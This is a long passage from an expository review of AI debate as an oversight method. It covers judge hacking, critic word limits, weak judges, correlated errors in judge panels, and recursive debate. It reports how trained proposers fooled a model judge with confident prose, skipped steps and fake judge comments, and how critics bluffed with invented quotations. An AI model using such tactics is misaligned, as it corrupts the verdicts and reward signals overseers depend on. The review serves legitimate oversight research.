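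In protocol A, the proposer writes a solution and the judge rules on it, as in ordinary RLAIF. In AB, a critic with the same weights attacks the solution before the judge rules. In ABA, the proposer then replies to the critic. The proposer and critic can reason at length in private, but the judge sees only what they choose to present. As before, the proposer receives the share r of the judge's votes and the critic, if there is one, receives 1 − r. As an upper benchmark, the researchers also trained a proposer on verified rewards, with the answer-checking program in place of the judge.

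If a share p of the solutions is correct, and the judge accepts correct solutions at rate f_T and wrong ones at rate f_F, the proposer's average reward is

r = p f_T + (1 − p) f_F.

The proposer can raise its expected reward by solving more problems. Each correct answer that replaces a wrong one adds f_T − f_F, the judge's discrimination, where f_T and f_F are the rates at which the judge accepts correct and wrong answers. The proposer can also raise its reward by getting more of its wrong answers accepted, which increases f_F. This shrinks f_T − f_F and so weakens the incentive to solve the problem, which can lead to more judge hacking.

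To detect this, Kenton and colleagues tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Let TP and FP be the numbers of correct and wrong solutions that the judge accepts, and FN and TN the numbers of correct and wrong ones it rejects. Then

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have no relation to the truth. Since the average reward r is also the share of solutions the judge accepts, the formula simplifies to

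MCC = (f_T − f_F) × √[p(1 − p) / r(1 − r)],

which is discrimination adjusted for how often the judge says yes. The invented figures below, with 70% of solutions correct, show that the coefficient falls whichever side is doing the hacking.

| | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Proposer's average reward | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound judge | 90% | 30% | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Proposer hacks the judge | 98% | 85% | 0.94 | 0.25 |
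| Critic hacks the judge | 15% | 2% | 0.11 | 0.19 |

Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking in these runs as a fall in MCC over training. Because the judge is frozen, such a fall must come from a change in what it reads. The debaters may have become manipulative, or the proposer may have improved, leaving mistakes that are subtler and harder for anyone to catch. A change in p also affects MCC slightly. With the sound judge's acceptance rates, MCC falls from 0.62 to 0.60 as p rises from 65% to 75%. The evidence for reward hacking is convincing when the reward rises while accuracy falls.

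### What the critic prevented

When the proposer trained alone, its reward kept rising, but its accuracy on held-out problems peaked and then declined, and the judge's MCC fell steadily. When it trained with a critic, MCC held steady for much longer and accuracy levelled off near its peak.

Peak accuracy was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one and 77.3% with verified rewards. The share of the gap that debate recovered is therefore

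(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 45%.

This percentage is less certain than it looks. The researchers pooled three runs without a critic and four debate runs with different word limits or prompts, but had only one run with verified rewards. Their lower bound for that run's peak is 75.9%, and if the true peak were that low, debate would have recovered about two-thirds of the gap. They report a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is higher than the lone proposer's, but warn that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

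They think the lack of a later decline matters more than the two extra points, and they are probably right. Without an answer key, a developer cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that reaches 73% and then deteriorates is much worse in practice than one that reaches 75% and stays there.

Part of this stability may come from slower learning rather than from the critic. To keep debate training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer. A model that learns more slowly may also take longer to learn to fool the judge. Still, when the researchers pitted saved versions of each role against slightly earlier and later ones, neither role was clearly still improving after about 40% of training. They also saw no clear cycles, such as the one Irving and colleagues had feared, in which debaters forget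 how to expose lies once nobody lies.

The lone proposer learned to write very confidently, skip difficult steps, sometimes declare the problem faulty, and insert fake comments from the judge or a critic. These fake comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training and in nearly all of them by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

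In one example from late in training, a boss places nine numbered letters, one at a time, on top of a secretary's pile, and the secretary always types the top letter. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunchtime, and the task is to count the possible orders for typing the remaining letters. The proposer reasoned that each of letters 1 to 7 either remains or does not, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possibilities, and wrote repeatedly in its reasoning that the judge would find this easy to follow. It had wrongly assumed that letter 9 always comes next. The secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive after some of the others are typed, so the correct count is 704. The judge restated the argument and accepted it. As on the Bali question, a critic could have pointed out the omission in one sentence.

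Tricks like these also carry over to new questions more easily than mathematical skill does. With verified rewards, the proposer earned much more on its training problems than on new ones, but the gap was far smaller with a judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's weaknesses are much the same on every problem, whereas each problem may need different mathematics. If so, a few exploitable training questions could teach the proposer a habit that works on any question.

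Some simpler remedies failed. Asking the judge to pick the better of two solutions to the same problem led to faster hacking than showing it a single solution, because the judge often preferred a solution for reasons other than correctness. The side-by-side consultancies that had helped Arnesen's judge were similar, but their two sides defended opposite answers, whereas two solutions to a mathematics problem can contain the same mistake and neither has to mention the other. Making the proposer write short numbered steps also made hacking worse.

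### How the critic learned to persuade

The stable results came only after the researchers limited the length of critiques. In preliminary runs without word limits, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge gave too much weight to length. Kenton and colleagues add that the proposer's accuracy collapsed in those runs. Without the limits, then, training shifted the power to mislead the judge from the proposer to the critic.

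One possible reason is the formula for the proposer's reward. If the judge rejects nearly everything, f_T and f_F are both close to zero, and so is their difference. A correct solution then earns hardly more reward than a wrong one, so the proposer has little to learn from. The critic also has a built-in advantage in AB because it can tailor its attack to a finished solution, while the proposer has to prepare for every possible attack.

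The researchers therefore penalised critiques and rebuttals that exceeded 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. All three limits kept training stable, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. They now think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless something restrains the players.

With the limits in place, critics did some useful work. In one published debate, the proposer had found the minimum of an expression by assuming that a quantity could reach its lower bound. The critic explained in fewer than 100 words that no permitted numbers reach that bound. The judge confirmed this and correctly rejected the solution, even though it tried at length to find the true minimum and failed. Debate should help weak judges in this way, by giving them an objection they can verify even when they can't solve the problem. In another debate,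 the critic invented a contradiction in a correct solution, but the judge worked through the algebra and rejected the objection.

These are selected examples, and the overall pattern was less encouraging. Early in training, critics often conceded that a solution was correct, but later they rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct work. They pointed out steps that the proposer had skipped, but they also quibbled over the wording of problems and tried to impress the judge with emphatic formatting and demands for a verdict.

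A word limit restricts careful explanations as well as quibbles. The critic can think privately for as long as it likes, so the limit does not stop it from finding a subtle error, but may stop it from explaining the error in terms that a weaker judge can follow. Every limit leaves room for a 30-word accusation, but even the loosest is too short for a 300-word demonstration. The restriction might therefore do the most damage on hard questions, where the judge most needs help. Setting a suitable limit is also harder without an answer key. A critic that wins nearly every debate is obvious, but one that unfairly wins an extra tenth of them would be much harder to spot.

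### A weaker judge and a right of reply

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words. This left the judge hardly able to solve problems itself, so it had to rely on the advisors.

The lone proposer hacked this judge very quickly. When the researchers added a critic, the judge held up better, but the critic came to rely mostly on bluffs, such as inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the question, and it easily swayed the judge. When they also added a rebuttal, the proposer responded with emphatic formatting and its own accusations.

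Yet the judge was most reliable with all three turns. Its MCC fell least in ABA, more in AB and most in A, and the proposer's accuracy followed the same order. When the debate included a rebuttal, the weakened judge trained the proposer almost as well as the standard judge did with only a critic. Its verdicts also seemed to focus more on the mathematics.

Persuasion and discrimination rose together. Two equally forceful speakers can partly cancel each other's rhetoric, as in the log-odds model above, and someone who can point to the original text can easily correct a false quotation. The published results do not show how much each of these contributed. The comparison between AB and ABA is less open to the objection about learning rates, because both train several roles together. In preliminary runs, the standard judge gained nothing from the rebuttal, probably because its performance had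 already levelled off with a critic.

### Does it matter if the critic lies?

As Kenton and colleagues describe the protocol, a critic that lies to the judge is working as intended as long as the proposer's answers improve. After training, the developer keeps only the proposer's first answer and discards the critic, the rebuttal and the judge. They compare the critic to a highly motivated lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whatever the merits of the case.

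Their experiments with deliberately bad instructions give this some support. When they told the proposer to write a convincing solution with a wrong answer, it did so at first, sometimes so clumsily that it mentioned the instruction. After training, it ignored the instruction and solved problems about as accurately as a proposer with normal instructions, apparently because being right was the easier way to win. When they also told the critic to mislead a weakened judge, the critic kept inventing errors throughout training and the judge's verdicts got worse, but the proposer's peak accuracy was roughly the same. As the researchers say, these are mild tests, because a model that has only been asked to deceive is easier to correct than one that has learned to deceive.

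The judge's verdicts can be quite poor and still be useful for training. If the critic persuades the judge to reject half of all correct solutions and 90% of wrong ones, the proposer loses most of its debates on hard problems, but replacing a wrong answer with a correct one still raises its chance of winning from 10% to 50%.

A stronger objection to a lying critic is that it shares its weights with the proposer, so the model a developer deploys has spent half its training learning to bluff. Kenton and colleagues argue that debate is worth having mainly because rewarding a model for getting away with bad behaviour may teach it to misbehave more generally. A critic that wins with an invented quotation has been rewarded in this way. The experiments measured only the correctness of mathematical answers, so it is still unknown whether the habit stays confined to the critic's role. Using separate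 weights for the critic would probably reduce the risk, but would double the memory needed.

### Knowing the verdict and getting it accepted

One of the smaller experiments, by Kenton and colleagues, gives the most direct evidence on what is lost by separating the roles. They froze the proposer and trained only the critic, this time with access to the answer key. In one version, the critic itself judged the solution and earned a reward when its verdict was right. In the other, it argued to the usual frozen judge and earned a reward when the judge's verdict was right. Unlike an ordinary critic's reward, neither reward encouraged attacks on correct solutions.

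When trained as a judge, the model learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, including on new problems, but it improved only slowly when trained as an advisor. The researchers warn against comparing the two rewards directly because the tasks differ. But both versions started from the same model and used the same answer key, so the advisor's slow progress was probably due to the difficulty of getting another model to agree, rather than an inability to recognise wrong solutions.

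Here, separating the advisor and judge roles blocked persuasion toward true answers as well as false ones. A judge who often rejects good advice can be less accurate than the advisor alone, as happened to some of the people who questioned a mostly reliable chatbot.

Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may have stuck too closely to its first answer, or been too noisy to reward good explanations consistently. Either would slow learning. If a clear and honest explanation raises the chance of a right verdict from 60% to 75%, the advisor's reward rises by only 0.15 on average, whereas a model that judges for itself gets a full point for a right verdict.

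The judge's resistance to persuasion can't be the whole explanation, because a critic without word limits had persuaded the same kind of judge to reject nearly everything. It seems much easier to get this judge to reject solutions in general than to reject only the wrong ones. Its usual instructions may contribute to the problem, because they warn that the critic has been told to find flaws even in correct solutions. That warning makes sense for an ordinary critic, but it would lead the judge to discount an honest one.

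This does not justify letting a model grade itself. The model became a good judge only because it had the answer key, and a developer who has one can train the proposer on it directly. Without a key, an advisor that also gives the verdict is the same as OpenTrust. The experiment does suggest that better-informed advisors would not help this judge much, which was also true in the 2024 logic debates.

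### Why other groups got different results

Kenton and colleagues discuss a concurrent project that trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, in a similar game on an easier set of mathematics problems. The proposer also became more accurate, but the judge became less reliable as training went on. Critics learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive terms, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. In a version with four turns, critics learned to agree with the solution at first and attack it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer respond.

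The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. In both, a critic allowed to write at length learned to hack the judge. The Qwen critics could write up to 768 tokens (several hundred words) at a time, while the successful Gemini critics were limited to 150 words. The Qwen critics also always spoke last, whereas in ABA the proposer does.

It is harder to explain why the Qwen proposer kept improving despite the hacked judge, while the Gemini proposer's accuracy collapsed when its critic had no word limit. Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen model had already mastered most of its problem set, both as a solver and as a critic. They think this is why the other researchers restricted how long the model could reason. A model that can already solve the problems may need only a weak training signal to learn to solve them with less reasoning. The Gemini model had to learn to solve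 problems it could not yet do, so losing the signal probably did more harm. The Qwen curves also come from a single random seed, and the researchers who ran that experiment had put more work into the prompts for debate than into those for the single-advisor baseline.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, questioned whether the critic needs training at all. Instead of training anything, it sampled 50 solutions to each problem from Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 50 critiques of each solution, and recorded how likely a weaker Qwen judge was to accept the solution after each critique. To imitate a proposer that had trained against the judge, the researchers calculated what would happen if it drew n solutions at random and submitted the one with the highest score. If a solution ranks k-th from the bottom among N, the probability of choosing it is

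(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With n = 10 and N = 50, the top-scoring solution is chosen 18% of the time instead of 2%. The same method strengthens the critic by picking the critique that lowers the judge's score the most. The procedure is cheap compared with training, although sampling the advisors for a version with rebuttals cost about $500 per question.

The main results cover 28 questions in programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. When the proposer optimised against the judge alone, it won more verdicts on the programming questions but gave fewer correct answers. Adding an ordinary critic removed this effect and also reduced judge hacking on the formal proofs. Making the critic more persuasive brought almost no further improvement on any of the three tasks. A rebuttal improved accuracy on the programming questions and puzzles but lowered it on the proofs.

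Even the useful critiques could be partly wrong. One incorrect program used a formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a small network. A weak critique gave six as the answer for a simple case, which matched the formula, and left the judge 59% confident that the program was right. A stronger critique gave four for the same case and reduced the judge's confidence to zero. The true value is five. The second critique was right that the program was wrong, but its own calculation was also wrong, and a judge that checked only whether the critique included a concrete counterexample would not have noticed.

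Arcadia Alignment's finding conflicts with Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, in which frozen critics did no better than having no critic. Choosing the best of a few solutions puts far less pressure on the proposer than a full training run, so the proposer may never have begun to exploit a fixed critic. The method also chooses separately for each question, so it cannot produce a trick that works across all of them, like the one the lone Gemini proposer learned. With a critic present, accuracy was close to its ceiling on some tasks, which left little room for a better critic to help. The researchers consider the value of optimising the critic unresolved.

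A follow-up analysis suggests why a critic could help without being especially adversarial. Extra critiques can help by letting the judge's scores be averaged over many ordinary critiques, or by turning up the single most damaging one. Averaging improved accuracy a great deal, but looking for the most damaging critique made little difference except on the programming questions with rebuttals. If the same were true in full training runs, developers could get much of the benefit by sampling several critiques from an untrained model, without teaching any model to bluff.

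## Judges who check claims, and judges in panels

Liu and colleagues point out that an objection helps a judge only if the judge recognises that it is sound. Khan and colleagues reviewed their human judges' wrong verdicts and found that some judges had gone along with a mistaken consultant without any plausible evidence, while others had misread a debate or missed its key evidence. But most of the wrong verdicts in debates came from the honest debater's poor choice of quotations, which a more careful judge could not have made up for. More depends on how the judge uses the material when the judge can see all of it.

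### Where a critic improved the verdicts

Elasky and colleagues studied this situation with five pairings of a stronger advisor model and a weaker judge. The advisor model wrote a solution as proposer, then decided as critic whether to agree with it. The proposer and critic each gave speeches in two rounds. The judge saw the problem, the solution and the speeches, and ruled on whether the solution was correct. The study compared this setup with open consultancy. The tasks were 976 programming-contest problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one.

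| Task | Advisors (solved alone) | Judge (solved alone) | Change in macro-F1 with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 points (p < 0.001) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 (p = 0.93) |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4 (p = 0.23) |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 (p < 0.01) |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 (61%) | Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 (p < 0.01) |

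The judge's own success at solving the problems does not explain the pattern. Gemini 3 Flash solved one puzzle in eight and gained a great deal from the critic, while gpt-oss-20B solved most of its programming problems and gained almost nothing. The tasks differ, but a judge can be a poor solver and still check well, since testing a proposed rule against the example grids is much easier than finding the rule.

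Macro-F1 needs some care. For each class of solution, correct or incorrect,

F1 = 2h / (2h + a + m),

where h is the number of solutions the judge rightly puts in that class, a the number it wrongly puts there and m the number it wrongly leaves out. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. Suppose 60% of solutions are correct. A judge who accepts everything is right 60% of the time, but its macro-F1 is only 0.375 because it scores zero on the incorrect solutions. A judge who flips a coin, however, scores about 0.49 while knowing just as little. A critic could therefore raise macro-F1 merely by making the judge less agreeable.

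The errors suggest that it did more than make the judges disagreeable. On the three pairings that improved, the judges' rate of endorsing wrong solutions fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points, while their rate of rejecting correct ones stayed roughly flat. A merely disagreeable judge would have rejected more correct solutions as well. These judges became harder to persuade and better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. Opus 4.5 started with a different bias. Without any arguments, it tended to reject correct solutions, and the largest change in its raw verdicts was towards accepting more of them.

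The critic's advantage depends partly on the prompt. When the judge was given simpler instructions, consultancy did better, and the critic's advantage on the larger Qwen pairing shrank from 14.0 points to 7.3. The researchers treat the smaller figure as the safer estimate. Adding a second independent consultant did not close the gap on the programming problems. In Arnesen and colleagues' experiments, most of debate's advantage had come from hearing two consultants, but those two defended opposite answers. Here the second consultant added more advocacy without checking the first one's solution.

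### Checking a claim or taking someone's word

Elasky and colleagues trace the split to two conditions. The critic must be better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than a judge who sees only the problem and the solution, and the judge must verify the critic's objection rather than summarise it as testimony. On the Bali question, verifying means working out that a passport that takes two weeks would arrive before a departure in three weeks, rather than weighing the critic's disagreement against the proposer's confidence. Even then, the judge takes the existence of the expedited service on trust.

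All the advisor models were better at checking solutions than at producing them, scoring 76–91% as verifiers and 60–74% as solvers. This was true in all five pairings, so it cannot explain why only three improved. The pairings differed in the critic's lead over the judge, which was slightly negative for the gpt-oss pairing and 0.7 points for the smaller Qwen pairing.

To measure whether judges checked claims, the researchers applied a questionnaire to the judges' written verdicts. One question was whether the judge had worked through its own derivation. The table gives the share of correct verdicts that passed. Each range covers the versions with and without rebuttals.

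| Pairing | Verified without a critic | Verified with a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 94–99% | 97–98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 78–88% | 91–100% |
| Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 98–100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 67–82% | 16–31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 61–67% | 25–53% |

In the two pairings that did not improve, judges checked claims less once a critic had spoken. They tended to summarise the disagreement instead of resolving it, as if having a critic meant they no longer needed to check claims themselves.

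Poor checking cannbe singled out as the cause of the failure, because the two pairings with a passive judge also lacked a better critic. The other three had both a better critic and a careful judge. Elasky and colleagues therefore call their diagnostic a hypothesis that their five pairings support. The gpt-oss judge also stopped most of its checking without becoming less accurate, so either its earlier checks had not helped much or the critic's opinion was about as good a guide.

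The successful judges may have deferred to the critic more than their verification rates suggest. With a critic present, their macro-F1 was within 3 points of the critic's own, and a judge who always copied the critic's verdict would match the critic's score exactly. The rates in the table cover only correct verdicts, so they don't measure how often these judges caught the critic's errors.

Deference did little harm in these experiments because the critics had not been trained to win and were free to agree. They mostly erred by endorsing wrong solutions and seldom invented objections. The trained critics of 2026 did invent objections, and Kenton and colleagues observe that convincing a model judge is often easier than solving the task. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) argues that a judge's verdict on an answer it is shown does not reliably track correctness. If a judge has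 learned to copy critics that were not trained to win, a critic trained on that judge's verdicts could easily mislead it.

### Why removing rebuttals made no difference

When Elasky and colleagues ended the exchange after the critic's opening, the judges' scores on the three successful pairings did not change measurably. The shortened and full debates led to the same verdict in 94–99% of cases. The opening already gave the judge a test to try, such as an input on which the program fails or an example grid that contradicts the proposed rule, and more argument rarely changes the result once the judge has tried it.

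Another possible reason is that these critics seldom raised false objections, which a proposer can expose in a rebuttal. Their typical mistake was to endorse a wrong solution, which put both advisors on the same side with nothing to rebut. In the Gemini training runs, by contrast, allowing a rebuttal helped a weakened judge whose critic had learned to bluff. Rebuttals are therefore probably more useful when the critic has been trained to win. Elasky and colleagues limit their conclusion to verdicts on finished answers and make no claim about the value of rebuttals in training.

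### Separate roles and shared errors

All five pairings used one developer's models, and the critic was the same model as the proposer. A judge biased toward its own model family's style would favor both advisors equally, but any blind spots the critic shared with the proposer would make the critic less useful.

The loss is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose the judge and the critic each misclassify 20% of solutions, and the judge can correctly settle three-quarters of their disagreements by checking.

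| Correlation between their errors | Both right | They disagree | Judge's final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 32% | 88% |
| 0.7 | 75.2% | 9.6% | 82.4% |
| 1 | 80% | 0% | 80% |

A critic that is no better than the judge can still help if it makes different mistakes, which qualifies the first of Elasky and colleagues' conditions. In the two pairings where the critic was no better than the judge, the models also came from the same family, which may partly explain why the critic didn't help.

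Errors are highly correlated between copies of one model. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) examined juries voting on LLMBar, a benchmark of paired answers to instructions, and reports error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 within juries of Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 within juries of MiniMax models. Juries that mixed model families were also less accurate than they would have been with independent errors, so mixing families did not by itself make the judges' errors independent. Stronger judges had smaller biases, but the strongest MiniMax model still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places.

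Carro and colleagues came closest to a cross-family test of debate, with Claude Opus 4.5 debaters arguing before judges from several developers. Without planted beliefs, the Claude judge, Claude Sonnet 4, became less accurate after the debates and GPT-5.2 became more accurate. Gemini 3 Flash went from 92.9% to 96.0%, which was not a significant change. These results would fit a judge doing worse with advisors from its own family, but GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly changed, and the judge that lost the most accuracy was a small open model from another family. The judges also differed in ability, and Carro and colleagues think Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close in ability to its advisors.

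### What a vote can correct

One remedy for an unreliable judge is to ask several. If each judge is right 70% of the time and errs independently, the majority is right 78% of the time with three judges and 87% with seven. *when consensus acquits*, a study of collective verdicts where someone may have captured the judges, points out that the standard theory relies on this independence when it treats each extra vote to convict as making guilt more likely. If the same influence has reached all the judges, extra votes are much weaker evidence of guilt.

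*SLMJury* (2026) gives a formula for the variance of a panel's error. If K judges each err with probability ε, and their errors have an average correlation ρ, the variance is

(1/K) ε(1 − ε)[1 + (K − 1)ρ].

If judges' errors are independent, the variance in the share of judges who err shrinks towards zero as the panel grows. If each judge has error rate ε and any two judges' errors have correlation ρ, the variance never falls below ε(1 − ε)ρ, and K judges are worth K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine models was worth between 2.0 and 2.4 independent votes, which by this formula implies a correlation of around 0.4. At the 0.95 typical of the Qwen3 juries, nine votes would be worth 1.05. In *SLMJury*'s tests, the best three-judge panel reached 89.61% accuracy, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge.

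These figures describe judges whom nobody is trying to fool. Voudouris, Witte and Akata consider judges who face a dishonest debater in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). As Carro and colleagues summarise their argument, systematic errors by the judge could let that debater win, and a diverse jury may reduce the risk. A debater who can choose what to claim has a reason to pick claims on which the judge errs, so the relevant measure is the judge's accuracy on the worst claims the debater can reach, rather than its average accuracy. Jurors with different weaknesses might block this strategy, because a claim that fools one of them need not fool the others. But if most jurors share a weakness, a majority vote preserves the error, and adding more jurors of the same kind does not help.

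An invented example shows that voting can even make the weakness easier to exploit. Suppose each judge is right 80% of the time on four-fifths of questions. On the remaining fifth, a shared bias makes the wrong answer attractive, and each judge is right only 20% of the time. One judge is right 68% of the time overall. A majority vote of seven judges, who are independent apart from the shared bias, is right 78% of the time. But on the biased questions, the wrong answer wins 97% of the time instead of 80%. An advisor that has learned to find those questions is rewarded more reliably, because voting removes the random variation that sometimes led a single judge to the right answer. For similar reasons, the Gemini judge that voted eight times on each solution in training could reduce its inconsistency but not its systematic errors.

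Better methods of combining scores also cannot remove a bias that most of the judges share. *RoPoLL* shows that when a panel averages its scores, a single corrupted judge can bias the result without limit. It proposes a robust average that tolerates corruption in up to half of the panel, which protects the result as long as most of the judges are sound.

### Votes by people and votes by copies of a model

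Carro and colleagues tested panels with human and model judges, using the debates described earlier. For the voting panels, 216 people judged separately, and the researchers later sorted their verdicts into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. The majority in these groups was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. When the researchers gave more weight to more confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both increases were significant after correction (p = 0.028).

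Most of the rise came from the debate, not the vote. Among individual members, 19.9% went from wrong to right and 6.9% from right to wrong, a net gain of 13 points, compared with 19 for the panels. The panels' final accuracy was also not far above that of individuals. In the single-judge experiment, 57.6% of people were right after the debate, and in the experiment with human deliberation, 63.0% were right before they talked. Three independent judges who are each right 60% of the time would reach a correct majority only 65% of the time, so a vote this small could not have added much.

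Weighting votes by confidence is reasonable if confident judges are right more often, and here they were. Accuracy was 61.3% across a pooled sample of judges but 75.0% among the 27.6% who reported a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. But the weighted vote got 47 of the 72 panels right and the simple vote got 45, a difference far too small to show that weighting helps. A trained advisor might also learn to make judges confident in wrong answers, as the consultants in the same study did without any training.

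The model panels consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with planted beliefs, split two against one or four against three. In the three-judge panels, the accuracy of simple voting rose from 50.5% before the debate to 53.8% afterwards, and that of weighted voting from 52.5% to 55.3%. Neither change was significant, and seven judges did no better than three. The researchers had given half of the panels a mistaken majority, so if the judges mostly keep their planted beliefs, a vote will be right about half of the time, however many judges take part. The panels therefore clearly illustrate Voudouris and colleagues' warning, but they are poor evidence of how often real panels would share an error.

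### Deliberation turns judges into advisors

When a panel only votes, each judge decides separately. If the judges deliberate after the debate, one who argues for an answer is acting as an advisor to the others, so the advisor and judge roles are no longer separate. A debater that has convinced one judge then has an advocate on the panel, who can argue for its answer when the opposing debater can no longer reply.

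Discussion made little difference to people's accuracy. Carro and colleagues put two to four participants in a chat room with a neutral coordinator for three to ten minutes. Accuracy was 63.0% after the debate and 62.2% after the discussion. In another condition, each person deliberated with two models, and accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the change was not significant. The researchers had assigned each model one of the two statements to defend, so participants were in effect reading a second, shorter debate rather than deliberating with fellow judges.

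In panels of three identical model judges, requiring consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% after the debate to 44.0% after deliberation (p = 0.022). Without the requirement, accuracy stayed at about 50%. Judges in the minority changed their answers more often than those in the majority (25.1% versus 8.2% without forced consensus, and 53.8% versus 5.1% with it), which looks like conformity. The debate had pushed judges further towards their planted beliefs, and this apparent conformity reversed much of that shift. During deliberation, accuracy fell from 97.1% to 84.7% among judges with correct beliefs and rose from 3.9% to 15.3% among those with mistaken beliefs.

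The loss of accuracy under forced consensus came from panels in which two of the three judges held the correct belief. Their accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%, while a rough calculation from the averages suggests that panels with a mistaken majority gained only about a point. Conformity alone would not lower average accuracy, because mistaken minorities would gain about as much as correct ones lost. Correct minorities also gave way more often than mistaken ones when panels deliberated without having to agree (25.8% versus 17.7% in panels of three). Carro and colleagues suggest that the incorrect views were more persuasive, or that judges committed more firmly to a false planted belief. If the second explanation is right, this difference is partly an effect of the instructions.

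Deliberation worked better in diverse panels, whose members came from five models by three developers. In diverse panels of seven, it raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = 0.006), while accuracy among seven copies of Claude fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, which was not significant. The direction of persuasion also reversed, with mistaken minorities in the diverse panels adopting the correct answer 27.8% of the time and correct minorities abandoning it 11.1% of the time. Diverse panels of three also had an advantage, but it was not significant. Part of the six-point gain in the seven-judge panels only recovered accuracy lost earlier, since they had been right 61.3% of the time before they read the debate.

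Diversity may not explain the improvement. The researchers gave the judges in the diverse panels different demographic personas as well as different underlying models, so either could be responsible. Some of the added models were also more accurate judges than Claude Sonnet 4, and a panel can improve because its weaker members follow a stronger one. On a different task, *SLMJury* found that debate among judges never beat the strongest member working alone. Carro and colleagues tried only two panel sizes. They also held no votes in their diverse panels, so a simple vote among the same seven judges might have done just as well.

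## Protocols that leave the judge only small questions

The judges in the experiments so far read whole speeches, so tone, length and speaking order could all affect their verdicts. Theorists have mostly studied a stricter kind of debate, in which fixed rules narrow the dispute to one small question and the judge answers only that. The judge never weighs one speech against another, so there is much less opportunity for rhetoric to influence the verdict.

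### Narrowing a dispute

Irving and colleagues gave the example of counting the prime numbers up to some large limit. In a small version, Alice claims there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six. She has to split the range in half and give a count for each half, and Bob then picks the half whose count he thinks is wrong.

| Disputed range | Alice's count | Alice's split | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
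| 1–16 | 7 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

The judge checks that the counts in each row add up and that 15 is prime. It is 3 × 5, so Alice loses. She would have lost whatever counts she gave, because if the counts for two halves add up to a wrong total, at least one of them is wrong. If she had truthfully claimed six, Bob could have disputed any half and she would have been right at every step. Each round halves the range, so a dispute about the first million numbers takes 20 rounds.

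Researchers call this recursive debate, and it can also be done in ordinary language. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which one model writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coder traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes one step, a call to a software library. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version of the library. A person can then settle the dispute by looking up the version number, without understanding the rest of the code.

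In both examples, Bob has to know where the error is. He can count the primes up to 16 himself, but counting those up to a number with hundreds of digits would take far too long. The 2018 result about the power of debate avoided this difficulty by giving the debaters unlimited computing power.

### How little the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, keep the assumption of unlimited computing power and ask how many bits of a debate the judge must read. They use cross-examination, a technique that Barnes and Christiano introduced in 2020. Alice writes out the result of every step in a computation, and Bob names one step that does not follow from its inputs. If the computation has s steps, each a simple operation on two bits, the judge reads log₂ s bits to learn which step Bob means, one bit for Alice's result and two bits for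 its inputs. The total is

log₂ s + 3,

or about 23 bits for a computation of a million steps. No protocol can manage with fewer than log₂ n bits if the answer depends on all n bits of the input.

Cross-examination can also shorten the judge's own reasoning. Suppose a judge would normally have to read a long debate and work through a lengthy calculation to reach a verdict. Alice can write out that calculation as well, and Bob can point to a step she gets wrong. The researchers conclude that, for every question debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits the judge needs to read grows only with log n, where n is the length of the input. For an input of a million bits, they give a figure of around 20, which is the minimum when the answer depends on the whole input. The number rises with the length of the judge's calculation, but the formula would give only 43 for a calculation of a trillion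 steps.

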